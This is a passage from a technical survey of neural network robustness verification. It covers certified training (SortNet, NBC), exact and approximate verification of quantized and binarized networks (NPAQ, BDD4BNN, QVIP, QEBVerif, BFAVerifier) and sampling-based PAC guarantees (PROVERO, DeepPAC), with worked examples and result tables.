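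Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would make training very slow, so the team fixed the weights as (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on, for some ρ between 0 and 1. Training can then drop each value at random with probability ρ and take the largest that remains. The k-th largest value is taken only if it stays and the k − 1 values above it all drop out. This has probability (1 − ρ)ρᵏ⁻¹, which is the value's weight, so the average result equals the weighted sum. For the values 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 with ρ = ½, both are 0.525. Setting ρ = 0 gives back the distance neuron.

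On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy, slightly better than the improved distance network on both. The gain was larger at 2/255, where certified accuracy rose from 54.12% to 56.67% and clean accuracy from 60.61% to 65.96%. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), failed on 41.50% of the test images at 8/255. Certified accuracy cannot exceed that figure, so a perfect verifier would add at most about one percentage point to SortNet's result.

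### Training neurons to keep the same state

In *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) kept ordinary ReLU networks and changed only how they were trained. The team came from ISCAS, SMU, Southwest University in Chongqing, the company RealAI and the University of Liverpool, and presented the work at a 2025 conference.

Their aim was to reduce the number of unstable neurons, which loosen the linear bounds and multiply the cases in branch and bound. The method, called NBC, rewards the network when its neurons keep the same on/off state across nearby inputs. For each training image x, it works as follows:

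1. Pick a random input x′ within the permitted distance of x.
2. Move x′ in several small steps to make the neurons' behaviour at x and x′ as different as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to classify x correctly and to make the behaviour at x and x′ more alike.

The program measures the cosine similarity between a layer's pre-ReLU values at x and at x′, because counting the neurons that change state would give no useful gradient. It compares the network's outputs separately. Cosine similarity is an imperfect substitute for the count. The vectors (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.998, although the second neuron has switched off.

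NBC does not certify networks itself, so the team checked them with α,β-CROWN, allowing 120 seconds per image, or 180 for CIFAR-10. They compared NBC with TRADES and Madry, two forms of adversarial training, which trains on attacked images, and with ReLU Stable, which penalises neurons whose computed range includes zero. Each pair in the table shows NBC and the other method with the most verified images. The first three pairs use the largest network for each dataset, with 2 to 2.5 million parameters, and the last uses a small one.

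| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Stable neurons | Verified images | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | NBC | 99.0% | 68.7% | 46.3% | 68.4 s |
| | TRADES | 99.1% | 17.2% | 2.3% | 111.8 s |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.1 | NBC | 81.6% | 84.4% | 63.3% | 20.4 s |
| | ReLU Stable | 86.2% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 68.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | NBC | 64.9% | 80.3% | 39.0% | 46.8 s |
| | TRADES | 69.5% | 53.4% | 24.0% | 77.7 s |
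| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (small network) | NBC | 51.8% | 57.7% | 7.5% | 34.3 s |
| | ReLU Stable | 56.0% | 10.8% | 1.0% | 54.3 s |

Liu and colleagues' claim that NBC speeds up verification while preserving accuracy holds for MNIST, but on the large Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks NBC's clean accuracy was about 5 to 11 points below its rivals'. They therefore also compared methods at similar accuracy, using the small CIFAR-10 network and a perturbation radius of 2/255. At about 69% clean accuracy, α,β-CROWN verified 92 of 200 images for NBC and 89 for ReLU Stable, but at 75% it verified 66 for NBC and only 3 for ReLU Stable.

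NBC was most useful when combined with other methods. On the large MNIST network at 0.2, adding it to Madry's adversarial training raised the verified share from 0.2% to 83.4%, and adding it to ReLU Stable raised it from 1.5% to 88.5%. Clean accuracy fell by half a point or less. On a smaller MNIST network, however, adding NBC to Madry's method reduced the number of verified images.

### Comparison with interval training

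The next table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The first six rows come from the SortNet paper. The last row comes from the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues, which includes results for CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network common in this research. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
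|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, 2018 | 97.88 / 91.79 | 61.46 / 44.79 | 50.99 / 29.19 | 26.46 / 14.85 |
| Interval training, 2021 | 97.67 / 93.10 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.71 / 17.64 |
| Distance network, first loss | 98.54 / 92.64 | 60.33 / 50.94 | 56.80 / 33.30 | – |
| Distance network, new loss | 98.56 / 93.20 | 60.61 / 54.12 | 54.30 / 40.06 | 12.57 / 11.04 |
| SortNet | 98.46 / 93.40 | 65.96 / 56.67 | 54.84 / 40.39 | – |
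| SortNet with ordinary top layers | – | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.13 / 39.99 | 25.69 / 18.18 |
| CNN-7, 2026 | – | 83.54 / 66.04 | 57.19 / 35.49 | 41.21 / 27.81 |

In 2022, SortNet had higher certified accuracy than interval training in all four settings. COLT, from ETH Zurich, did better than SortNet at a perturbation radius of 2/255, with 60.5% certified and 78.4% clean accuracy. But COLT took about 100,000 seconds to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

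Interval training has improved a great deal since then. Newer methods mix the interval bound with the result of an attack. In one version that De Palma describes, training uses the margin

(1 − α) × (margin under attack) + α × (lower bound from intervals).

Setting α = 1 gives pure interval training, and α = 0 gives adversarial training. A small α preserves more clean accuracy, but interval bounds alone may then be too loose to certify the network, so researchers use branch and bound after training. The 2026 CNN-7 networks come from a method of this kind.

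CNN-7 has much higher clean and certified accuracy than SortNet at the two smaller radii. At 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is 4.9 points higher, although its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on only 134 of the 10,000 CNN-7 images, and proving all of them robust would raise CNN-7's certified accuracy only to 36.83%, still below SortNet's.

The two results required very different amounts of computation. Certifying SortNet, a fully connected network, requires only its margin, whereas α,β-CROWN could spend up to 1,000 seconds on each CNN-7 image. For a similar evaluation, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) used a cluster with four Nvidia H100 processors in each node. SortNet's weakness at small radii may come partly from its lack of convolutional layers, which suit images. Its designers left a convolutional version to future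 work.

Liu and colleagues did not test NBC against interval training, which they describe as slow and prone to unstable gradients. NBC does worse in an indirect comparison, with at best 7.5% of images verified at 8/255, compared with 35.49% for CNN-7. The NBC figure comes from a small network, 200 images and a shorter time limit. Even with more time, no more than 25.3% of images could have been verified for that network, because the PGD attack succeeded on the rest.

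## Verifying quantized and binarized networks

The verifiers described so far treat a network's weights and neuron values as real numbers. Networks in cars, phones and other devices often use integers of 8 bits or fewer, because integer arithmetic needs less memory and energy. Engineers call this conversion quantization. Tesla's Full Self-Driving chip, for example, mainly runs 8-bit networks. Much of the research on verifying quantized networks comes from ShanghaiTech, the National University of Singapore (NUS) and Singapore Management University (SMU).

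### Why a proof may not survive rounding

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, use a common quantization rule. With f bits for the fractional part, a real number x becomes the integer

clamp(round(2ᶠ · x), lowest, highest),

where "clamp" replaces a value outside the allowed range with the nearest end of the range. With four signed bits, two of them fractional, the integers run from −8 to 7 and each step stands for 0.25. The number 1.2345 becomes 5, which stands for 1.25. The number 3 would become 12, so clamping turns it into 7, which stands for only 1.75.

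A small classifier shows what this can do to a proof. It has two inputs and two class scores:

A = 0.37x₁ + 0.37x₂

B = 0.38x₁ + 0.30x₂.

Let both inputs lie in [0.9, 1.1]. Then A − B = 0.07x₂ − 0.01x₁, which is at least 0.052, so class A always wins and an ordinary verifier can prove it. Rounding the weights to the nearest multiple of 0.25 gives

A = 0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂

B = 0.50x₁ + 0.25x₂.

Now B − A = 0.25x₁, so class B wins for every input in the set. The proof was correct, but the property is false for the network the device runs.

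A quantized network can also keep the right class where the original did not. Mirco Giacobbe, Thomas Henzinger and Mathias Lechner showed in 2020 that a network quantized after training can gain or lose robustness as the number of bits rises. Researchers therefore verify the quantized network directly.

### Neurons that count

A binarized network is the extreme case of quantization, with weights and activations of only +1 or −1. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products, rescales the sum with constants learned in training and outputs the sign of the result. Each product is +1 if the input matches the weight and −1 if it doesn't. If a of the n inputs match, the sum is a − (n − a) = 2a − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 when enough of its inputs match their weights, a condition logicians call a cardinality constraint.

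*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) works through a neuron with three inputs, each +1 or −1, and three weights of +1. After rescaling, the neuron fires when the sum of its inputs is at least −0.87. If a inputs are +1, the sum is 2a − 3, so the neuron fires when a ≥ 1.065, which means at least two inputs must be +1. Writing 0 for −1, it fires on 011, 101, 110 and 111, which are 4 of the 8 possible inputs.

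Since a binarized network has finitely many inputs, a verifier can measure how many of them violate a property. Baluta and colleagues, who worked at NUS, argue that this is often more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because a trained network usually has some adversarial examples. DeepSRGR could only give an upper limit on the share of violating inputs for a real-valued network. Two tools for binarized networks estimate the number or count it exactly.

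### NPAQ: estimating the count

NPAQ, the NUS tool, turns the network and the property into one logical formula, a list of clauses that must all be true. The three-input neuron needs only three clauses:

(x₁ or x₂), (x₁ or x₃), (x₂ or x₃).

Writing out every combination this way would take far too many clauses for a neuron with 100 inputs, so NPAQ encodes a circuit that sorts the input bits with the ones first. The k-th sorted bit is 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1.

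The sorting circuit adds helper variables, so counting the formula's solutions can count the same input more than once. For example, only one setting of x₁ and x₃ makes both equal to 1, but the encoded formula for this condition has two solutions because one helper variable can be either 0 or 1. NPAQ therefore counts each input setting that appears in a solution only once, and the team proved that this count equals the number of inputs with the property.

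Exact counting is intractable in general, so NPAQ passes the formula to an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. The basic method is as follows:

1. Choose random conditions that split the solutions into groups of roughly equal size.
2. Use a logic solver to list the solutions in one group.
3. Multiply their number by the number of groups.
4. Repeat with new random conditions, so that a large error becomes unlikely.

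For the three-input neuron, the condition "x₁ equals x₂" keeps two solutions, 110 and 111, and doubling gives the correct count of 4. The condition "an even number of inputs are 1" keeps three solutions, and doubling gives 6, so one split is not enough.

The user chooses an error factor ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate satisfies

true count/(1 + ε) ≤ estimate ≤ (1 + ε) × true count.

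The experiments used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is 900, the estimate lies between 500 and 1,620 with at least 80% confidence. The guarantee also holds for very rare violations, which would take impractically many random samples to estimate.

The team built 1,056 formulas from 84 networks with 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Encoding a network took at most a minute, and NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within 24 hours each. Of the 31 that timed out, 27 came from the largest architecture, which has three hidden layers and 400 hidden neurons.

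The robustness tests used MNIST digits reduced to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels. On the largest architecture, NPAQ estimated that 13% of the images within two pixel flips of a test image were adversarial, compared with 39% of those exactly five flips away. The five-flip estimate is less reliable because NPAQ timed out on 17 of the 30 test images.

On three fairness questions, reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 for greater precision multiplied the running time by 11 to 26 but changed the estimates by at most about 10%.

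Baluta and colleagues also compared ordinary binarized networks with adversarially trained ones. The ordinary networks had fewer adversarial inputs in 11 of 16 comparisons, which the team took as support for an earlier claim that ordinary networks are more robust. But the estimates in each pair differed by less than a factor of two, and the stated guarantee allows each estimate to be off by a factor of 1.8, which is too much error to establish which networks were more robust.

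### BDD4BNN: counting exactly

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) replaced the formula with a binary decision diagram, a flowchart that checks one input bit at a time, always in the same order, and merges identical parts. The team came from ShanghaiTech and the University of Surrey.

The diagram for the three-input neuron has four questions:

- It asks for x₁ first, then for x₂. There are two separate x₂ questions, one for each value of x₁.
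- If both bits are 1, the neuron fires. If both are 0, it doesn't.
- If exactly one is 1, both routes lead to the same x₃ question, and the neuron fires if x₃ is 1.

The program can count the inputs that make the neuron fire from the bottom up, without listing them. The neuron fires for half the inputs that reach the x₃ question. It fires for ¾ of those that reach the x₂ question with x₁ = 1, and for ¼ of those that reach it with x₁ = 0. The average of ¾ and ¼ is ½, so the neuron fires for 4 of the 8 inputs.

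A single neuron's diagram is small, with about k(n − k) nodes for a threshold of k among n inputs. Combining the neurons is harder. BDD4BNN joins the diagrams within each layer, then joins the layers, considering only the values the previous layer can produce. The result is one diagram per class, representing all the inputs in the chosen set that the network assigns to that class.

The combined diagrams can become enormous. Over the full input space, the largest network that BDD4BNN handled had only 36 inputs and 25 hidden neurons, and it took three hours and about 153 million nodes. A network with 64 inputs exceeded the eight-hour limit. When only a few pixels could flip, the tool handled networks with 784 inputs and up to 200 hidden neurons, and it completed every case with up to four flips.

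Wide layers are a greater obstacle than large images. For a network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50, building the diagrams for up to five flips took 403 seconds on average. For a network with only 100 inputs but a hidden layer of 100, the average was 17,399 seconds, and all ten cases with six flips ran out of memory.

BDD4BNN and NPAQ both attempted 120 robustness problems with two to four flips. BDD4BNN solved all of them and NPAQ solved 115. BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ on average. On three of the four networks, its speedup shrank quickly as the number of flips increased. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, for example, it was 416 times as fast for two flips, 40 times for three and 5 times for four. On the fourth network, which has 784 inputs and narrow layers, the speedup grew from 693 times for two flips to 1,250 times for four.

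Zhang and colleagues also used the exact counts to check NPAQ's estimates. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the guaranteed factor of 1.8. That is three short of the guaranteed 80%, which could easily be chance. The size of the errors is more surprising, since NPAQ's estimates had barely changed when its developers tightened ε. The two tools may have defined a violation differently for images that the network already misclassified. One of the supposedly exact averages also looks wrong. For one network, the share of adversarial inputs jumps from 26% for up to three flips to 97% for up to four, while NPAQ's estimate is 32%.

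Once the diagrams exist, answering further questions takes little extra work. For example, BDD4BNN showed that every adversarial image within two flips of a certain handwritten 1 was misread as a 2. NPAQ would need a new formula and a new count for each such question.

### QVIP: several bits per number

Decision diagrams become too large when each neuron has more than two possible values. QVIP, by researchers from ShanghaiTech, East China Normal University, SMU and Birkbeck in London, instead uses integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear constraints.

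A neuron in the paper's example uses six bits and computes

y = clamp(round((9x₁ − 20x₂)/16), 0, 63).

The lower limit of 0 has the same effect as a ReLU. For the stored inputs x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2, the fraction is 3.125, so y = 3.

The output jumps from one whole number to the next, so QVIP gives each possible value its own 0/1 variable, v₀ to v₆₃. Four constraints then describe the neuron exactly:

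- v₀ + v₁ + … + v₆₃ = 1, so the solver selects exactly one value.
- y = 0·v₀ + 1·v₁ + … + 63·v₆₃, so y equals the selected value.
- Two inequalities keep the fraction in the interval that rounds to that value. If v₃ = 1, for example, the fraction must be at least 2.5 and less than 3.5. The intervals for 0 and 63 extend outwards without limit, which takes care of clamping.

QVIP adds constraints requiring that the input be permitted and that a wrong class score highest, so any solution is a counterexample. The encoding is sound and complete.

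Interval analysis reduces the number of variables. If x₁ lies in [6, 14] and x₂ in [0, 6], the fraction lies between −4.125 and 7.875. The output must then be one of the nine values from 0 to 8, so QVIP can drop the variables for the other 55.

The main comparison was with an SMT-based verifier that Henzinger, Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić published in 2021. The table shows the share of MNIST problems on 6-bit networks that each tool solved within two hours on one processor thread. A radius of 4 lets each pixel change by up to 4 of its 255 brightness steps.

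| Hidden layers | Radius | SMT-based verifier | QVIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 54.6% | 100% |
| 100 | 1 | 83.7% | 100% |
| 100 | 4 | 0% | 80.8% |
| 64 and 32 | 1 | 42% | 98% |
| 64 and 32 | 4 | 0% | 20.4% |

On problems that the SMT-based verifier could solve, QVIP was usually more than 100 times as fast. Adding a second hidden layer of just 32 neurons made the problems much harder for both tools.

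Networks quantized to 8 bits were often easier to verify than 6-bit ones, even though more bits mean more variables per neuron. With the two-layer network at radius 6, QVIP solved 4% of the problems at 6 bits and all of them at 8 bits, taking about half a second for each 8-bit problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the hardest radii are those close to the point where a network stops being robust. The 8-bit networks were more robust, so a radius of 6 was well below that point.

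The MNIST networks with 4, 6, 8 and 10 bits all classified about 97% of test images correctly, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference in robustness. For the network with 64 hidden neurons, QVIP could prove robustness at an average radius of 5 with 4 bits and 9 with 6 bits. These averages exclude the images on which the search ran out of time, which were 41 out of 100 at 4 bits and 32 out of 100 at 6 bits. Extra bits helped more consistently than in the 2020 study by Giacobbe and colleagues, possibly because these networks were trained with rounding in place and the earlier ones were not.

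### QEBVerif: how far the two networks differ

A developer who already has a proof for the original network may want to know how much quantization changed the network's output. In *QEBVerif*, Zhang, Song and Sun (2022) try to prove that, for every input in a set, a score of the quantized network stays within a chosen error bound ε of the original network's score.

If this holds for all the scores and the original proof shows that the right class leads by at least 2ε, the right class still wins after quantization. For classifiers, however, QEBVerif checks only the score of the predicted class, so a successful check limits the change in that score but doesn't by itself prove that the classification stays the same.

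A simple approach would compute an output range for each network and subtract one from the other. This is very imprecise, because it allows the two networks to receive different inputs. QEBVerif tracks the difference itself through the layers, a technique that Brandon Paulsen and colleagues had developed for pairs of ordinary networks. Write w and x for an original weight and input, and w′ and x′ for the quantized ones. Then

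w′x′ − wx = w′(x′ − x) + (w′ − w)x.

Both terms on the right are small if the two networks are similar. Suppose w = 1.2 and w′ = 1.25, x lies in [0.4, 0.8], and x′ − x lies in [−0.05, −0.025]. The first term lies in [−0.0625, −0.03125] and the second in [0.02, 0.04], so the difference between the products lies in [−0.0425, 0.00875]. If the quantized network then rounds to the nearest 0.25, it can add an error of up to 0.125 either way, which widens the range to [−0.1675, 0.13375]. Subtracting the separate ranges, [0.5, 1] and [0.48, 0.96], would give [−0.46, 0.52], which is more than three times as wide.

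The activation functions complicate this, because the original network has a ReLU and the quantized one has a clamp with a lower and an upper limit. QEBVerif distinguishes 18 combinations, depending on which side of each limit the two neurons' values may fall, and has a rule for each.

A more precise version writes the differences as linear expressions in the inputs. It extends DeepPoly to quantized networks by adding 0.5 to the upper expression and subtracting 0.5 from the lower one wherever the network rounds. It also encloses the bend at the upper clamping limit between two lines, as DeepPoly does for the bend in a ReLU.

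The team tested 8-bit networks on 30 MNIST images with five error bounds each, making 150 problems per network. Each pixel could change by up to 3 brightness steps.

| Hidden layers | Proved by subtracting ranges | Proved with interval differences | Proved with linear expressions | Average time with linear expressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 64 | 135 | 136 | 1.4 s |
| 2 of 100 | 0 | 66 | 108 | 2.8 s |
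| 3 of 100 | 0 | 0 | 86 | 4.6 s |
| 2 of 512 | 1 | 50 | 128 | 21 s |
| 4 of 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 274 s |

Some of the unproved bounds may be false, in which case no method could prove all 150. The linear expressions also did badly at very low precision. They proved none of 25 problems for an ACAS Xu network at 4 bits, while plain subtraction proved 15. At 10 bits, they proved all 25 and subtraction proved none.

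If difference propagation cannot prove the bound, QEBVerif encodes both networks exactly in one mixed-integer program and searches for an input on which their scores differ by ε or more. It also gives the solver the difference ranges already computed for the hidden neurons. Zhang and colleagues report that this step settled many of the remaining problems.

Earlier tools for comparing two networks could handle rounded weights but not rounded neuron values. In the paper's small example, rounding only the weights changes the output by at most 0.044 over one input set, while rounding the neuron values as well changes it by up to 0.067.

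### Choosing the number of bits and training for it

The tools above check a quantized network whose precision is already fixed. Quadapter, a 2024 tool by several of the same researchers, chooses the number of bits so that a given property still holds. For each layer, it looks for a set of values from which the rest of the network is certain to satisfy the property. It then gives the preceding layer enough bits to keep its values inside that set.

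In the two-class example, one more bit would have been enough. With three fractional bits, 0.37 and 0.38 both become 0.375, and 0.30 becomes 0.25. Then A − B = 0.125x₂, so class A wins for all permitted inputs.

*CEG4N* (2022) describes a different search, which resembles CEGAR. An optimizer proposes a quantized network, and a verifier for C programs checks whether it is equivalent to the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the optimizer accounts for it in its next proposal. This method preserves the original network's behaviour in general, whereas Quadapter is designed to preserve a particular property.

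Developers can also train a low-precision network to be easy to certify. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) adapts interval training to networks that round their values. Rounding and clamping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the program can round and clamp both ends of a range, and the new range will still contain every possible result.

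Lechner and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for training and certifying robust quantized networks. They did the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, and presented it at a conference in 2023. It is not a Singaporean result, although one coauthor, Žikelić, later joined SMU in Singapore.

### Faults in stored weights

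Robustness proofs normally assume that the weights stay fixed while the input changes. An attacker who can alter a device's memory might instead flip a few bits of the stored weights. Earlier studies had suggested that quantized networks resist such attacks better than real-valued ones, but no verifier could prove that a particular network was safe from them.

*Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang and Huang, 2025) introduced BFAVerifier to fill this gap. The tool aims either to prove that no such attack exists or to identify every vulnerable parameter. Yedi Zhang, who had worked on all the ShanghaiTech tools above, was by then at NUS.

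BFAVerifier replaces a weight with a symbol that stands for the values it could take after a fault, then computes bounds guaranteed to contain all the resulting outputs. For example, flipping one bit of the 4-bit weight 5 (0101 in binary) changes it to 4, 7, 1 or −3. If the property holds for every weight in [−3, 7], no single flip of this weight can break it. If the analysis cannot prove this, the weight may still be safe, because the range also contains numbers such as 0 and 2 that no single flip can produce.

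### Network sizes and arithmetic assumptions

Papers on quantized networks often include the input pixels when they count neurons. QVIP's largest network has 894 neurons by that count, but 784 are pixels and only 100 are hidden. The next table counts only hidden neurons.

| Tool | Bits | Most hidden neurons tested | Weights or parameters in that network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPAQ | 1 | 400 | 51,410 | Estimated number of violations |
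| BDD4BNN | 1 | 200 | about 47,000 | Exact number of violations |
| QVIP | 4–10 | 100 | about 79,000 | Proof or counterexample |
| QEBVerif | 4–10 | 4,096 | about 4 million | Bound on the change in a score |

These networks are much smaller than the largest real-valued ones, such as the Tiny ImageNet network in the MpBP tests, which has about 470,000 neurons. For its largest network, QEBVerif also relies on the approximate step, which proved fewer than a fifth of the 8-bit problems. The international competition has since included a binarized traffic-sign benchmark.

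The proofs also depend on how the device does arithmetic. QVIP assumes that a device computes each weighted sum exactly, rounds it once to the nearest whole number and then clamps it. When a number is halfway between two whole numbers, QVIP's encoding rounds up, so 2.5 becomes 3. Many systems instead round such ties to the nearest even number, here 2. A device that does this, or that rounds at intermediate steps, runs a slightly different network from the one in the proof.

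The solver is another source of error, as it is for real-valued networks. QVIP and QEBVerif use Gurobi, a commercial solver that uses floating-point arithmetic and accepts small violations of its constraints. QEBVerif also treats the original network as a function on real numbers, although such networks normally run in 32-bit floating point.

NPAQ and BDD4BNN avoid most of these problems because their final formulas and diagrams contain only zeros and ones. But their MNIST results apply to images that have been converted to black and white and, in most cases, shrunk. A small change to the original image could flip many of those pixels or none of them.

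## Guarantees from sampling

Most of the verifiers described so far need access to a network's weights, and few can handle networks with tens of millions of neurons. A customer who uses image recognition as a cloud service cannot see the weights. In both situations, a tester can still run the network on many random inputs and draw a statistical conclusion from the outputs. PROVERO, from the National University of Singapore, and DeepPAC, from ISCAS and its partners, work this way.

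### How a PAC guarantee differs from a proof

Suppose a tester draws K random inputs from the permitted set. If a share ε of all the permitted inputs violates the property, the network has a (1 − ε)ᴷ chance of passing all K tests. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that a network that fails on 1% of inputs still passes 100 random tests 37% of the time. With 688 tests, the chance falls below 0.1%. A tester who sees 688 passes can therefore state with 99.9% confidence that less than 1% of the inputs violate the property.

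This is a PAC guarantee, short for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to the error rate ε, the share of inputs that may still violate the property. "Probably" refers to the chance δ that the random sample was misleading, which gives a confidence of 1 − δ. A confidence of 99.9% means that the test has at most a 0.1% chance of approving a network that fails the standard, not that a particular network has a 99.9% chance of being robust.

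A proof allows neither kind of error. The difference is large because even a small share of an input set can contain a huge number of inputs. For example, 1% of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white MNIST images is more than 2⁷⁷⁷ images.

Sampling has the advantage that the 688 tests would be enough for a network of any size. Exact answers are much harder to obtain. In *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) proved that even deciding whether the share of violations is below a given limit is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The team, from two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, therefore used a statistical test and ran it on networks with more than 100 layers.

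In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) of the Singapore University of Technology and Design criticise such guarantees for stacking one probability on another, which makes the result hard to interpret and requires the user to justify both ε and δ. They propose a single measure called tower robustness, also based on hypothesis testing.

Some verifiers combine sampling with linear bounds. DualApp uses samples only to choose its linear bounds, so the bounds remain sound. PT-LiRPA, the tool in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), uses samples to estimate the ranges themselves. This gives tighter bounds, but they are only probabilistically sound.

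### PROVERO: testing against a threshold

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) introduced PROVERO in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. Some of them had earlier built NPAQ, which counts violations in binarized networks. PROVERO only needs to run the network. The user supplies a property, a distribution of inputs to sample from, a threshold θ, a tolerance η and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, PROVERO returns "yes" if the share of violating inputs is at most θ, and "no" if it is above θ + η. Between those values, either answer is acceptable.

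The obvious method is to estimate the share to within η/2, which takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, or more than 55 million for θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. If the true share is 0.3, far above the threshold, most of these samples are unnecessary, and PROVERO needs 4,246.

It saves samples by starting with easier comparisons. To distinguish a share of at most θ₁ from a share above θ₂, it needs

N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

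samples. At 99% confidence, distinguishing 5% from 10% takes 1,283 samples, while distinguishing 10% from 10.1% takes about 4.6 million. PROVERO therefore tries wide gaps first:

1. Test a gap below the threshold, initially from 0 to θ. If the share appears to be at the low end, stop and answer "yes".
2. Test a gap above the threshold, initially from θ + η to 1. If the share appears to be at the high end, stop and answer "no".
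3. Otherwise, halve both gaps by moving their outer ends towards the threshold, and repeat.
4. Once both gaps have shrunk to η, run one last test between θ and θ + η and report the result.

Each test could give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ among the largest number of tests it might run.

The experiments covered 33 MNIST networks with up to about 90,000 hidden neurons, and five networks with 15 to 50 million hidden neurons trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. PROVERO returned "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the ImageNet cases. An ImageNet case took roughly 640,000 to 750,000 samples on average, and a little over half an hour on one graphics processor. ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich, timed out on all the ImageNet networks. On MNIST, its zonotope analysis was inconclusive for more than half the inputs when the perturbation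 exceeded 0.05.

A "yes" guarantees only that the share is at most θ + η, which can be well above the threshold θ. Some of the MNIST tests used θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, so the bound was 0.0011, or 11 times the threshold.

*ProCerDCL*, co-written by a researcher at Nanyang Technological University, replaces the series of gaps with a single test. It updates a confidence interval as samples arrive and stops when the whole interval is at or below θ or above θ + η. If neither happens within a fixed number of samples, it gives no verdict. In searches for the largest acceptable radius, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many samples as *ProCerDCL*, even though *ProCerDCL* is stricter, counting both "yes" and "no" as errors when the share is between θ and θ + η.

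### DeepPAC: fitting a simple model

PROVERO records whether each sample passes, but not how close the network came to changing its answer. DeepPAC uses this extra information. Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*, which appeared at a conference in 2022, define Δ(x) as a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. It is negative when the correct class wins. For each rival, DeepPAC fits a simple function to Δ:

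1. Draw K random inputs and record Δ for each.
2. Use linear programming to find coefficients for c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ that keep this function within the smallest possible margin λ of Δ at every sample.
3. Find the function's largest value over the whole input set by moving each input to the end of its range that raises the function. If this value plus λ is below zero for every rival, report the network as robust.

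The required number of samples comes from scenario optimization, a technique from control engineering:

K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + v),

where v is the number of unknowns in the linear program. With this many samples, the margin λ holds for all but a share ε of inputs, with confidence 1 − δ.

Li and colleagues work through a network with two inputs in [−1, 1] and two classes. The unknowns are c₀, c₁, c₂ and λ, so v = 4. For an error rate of 0.01 and a confidence of 0.999, K must be at least 200 × (6.908 + 4), which rounds up to 2,182. The fitted function is

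−22.405 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821.

Its largest value is −10.510, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.689, so the network passes.

Passing implies an ordinary PAC guarantee, because Δ is negative wherever the margin holds. But passing is harder than having every sample succeed, since the function plus λ must be negative over the whole set, including corners far from any sample.

### Making large images feasible

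An MNIST classifier takes 784 pixels as input and has nine rival classes, so the full linear program has 7,065 coefficients. With the same error rate and confidence, it would need about 1.4 million samples. Even with a lenient error rate of 0.4, the program had more than 630,000 constraints and ran out of memory at 10 GB. DeepPAC uses three shortcuts to avoid this.

Component-based learning fits each rival class separately, which replaces one huge program with nine smaller ones. Combining the nine guarantees would give a weaker one, so DeepPAC then draws fresh samples and computes a single new margin, λ, for all the functions together. Because the coefficients are already fixed, λ is the only unknown, and 1,582 samples are enough.

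In focused learning, DeepPAC first makes a rough fit, then refits only the largest coefficients on a second batch of samples and leaves the rest unchanged. A second batch of 8,000 samples is enough to refit 32 coefficients at the same error rate and confidence.

For ImageNet, even the rough fit has too many coefficients. DeepPAC first divides the image into a 32 × 32 grid, and all the pixels in a square share one coefficient per colour channel. It then takes the most important quarter of the squares, splits each into four, and fits again. It does this six times, with 20,000 samples each time.

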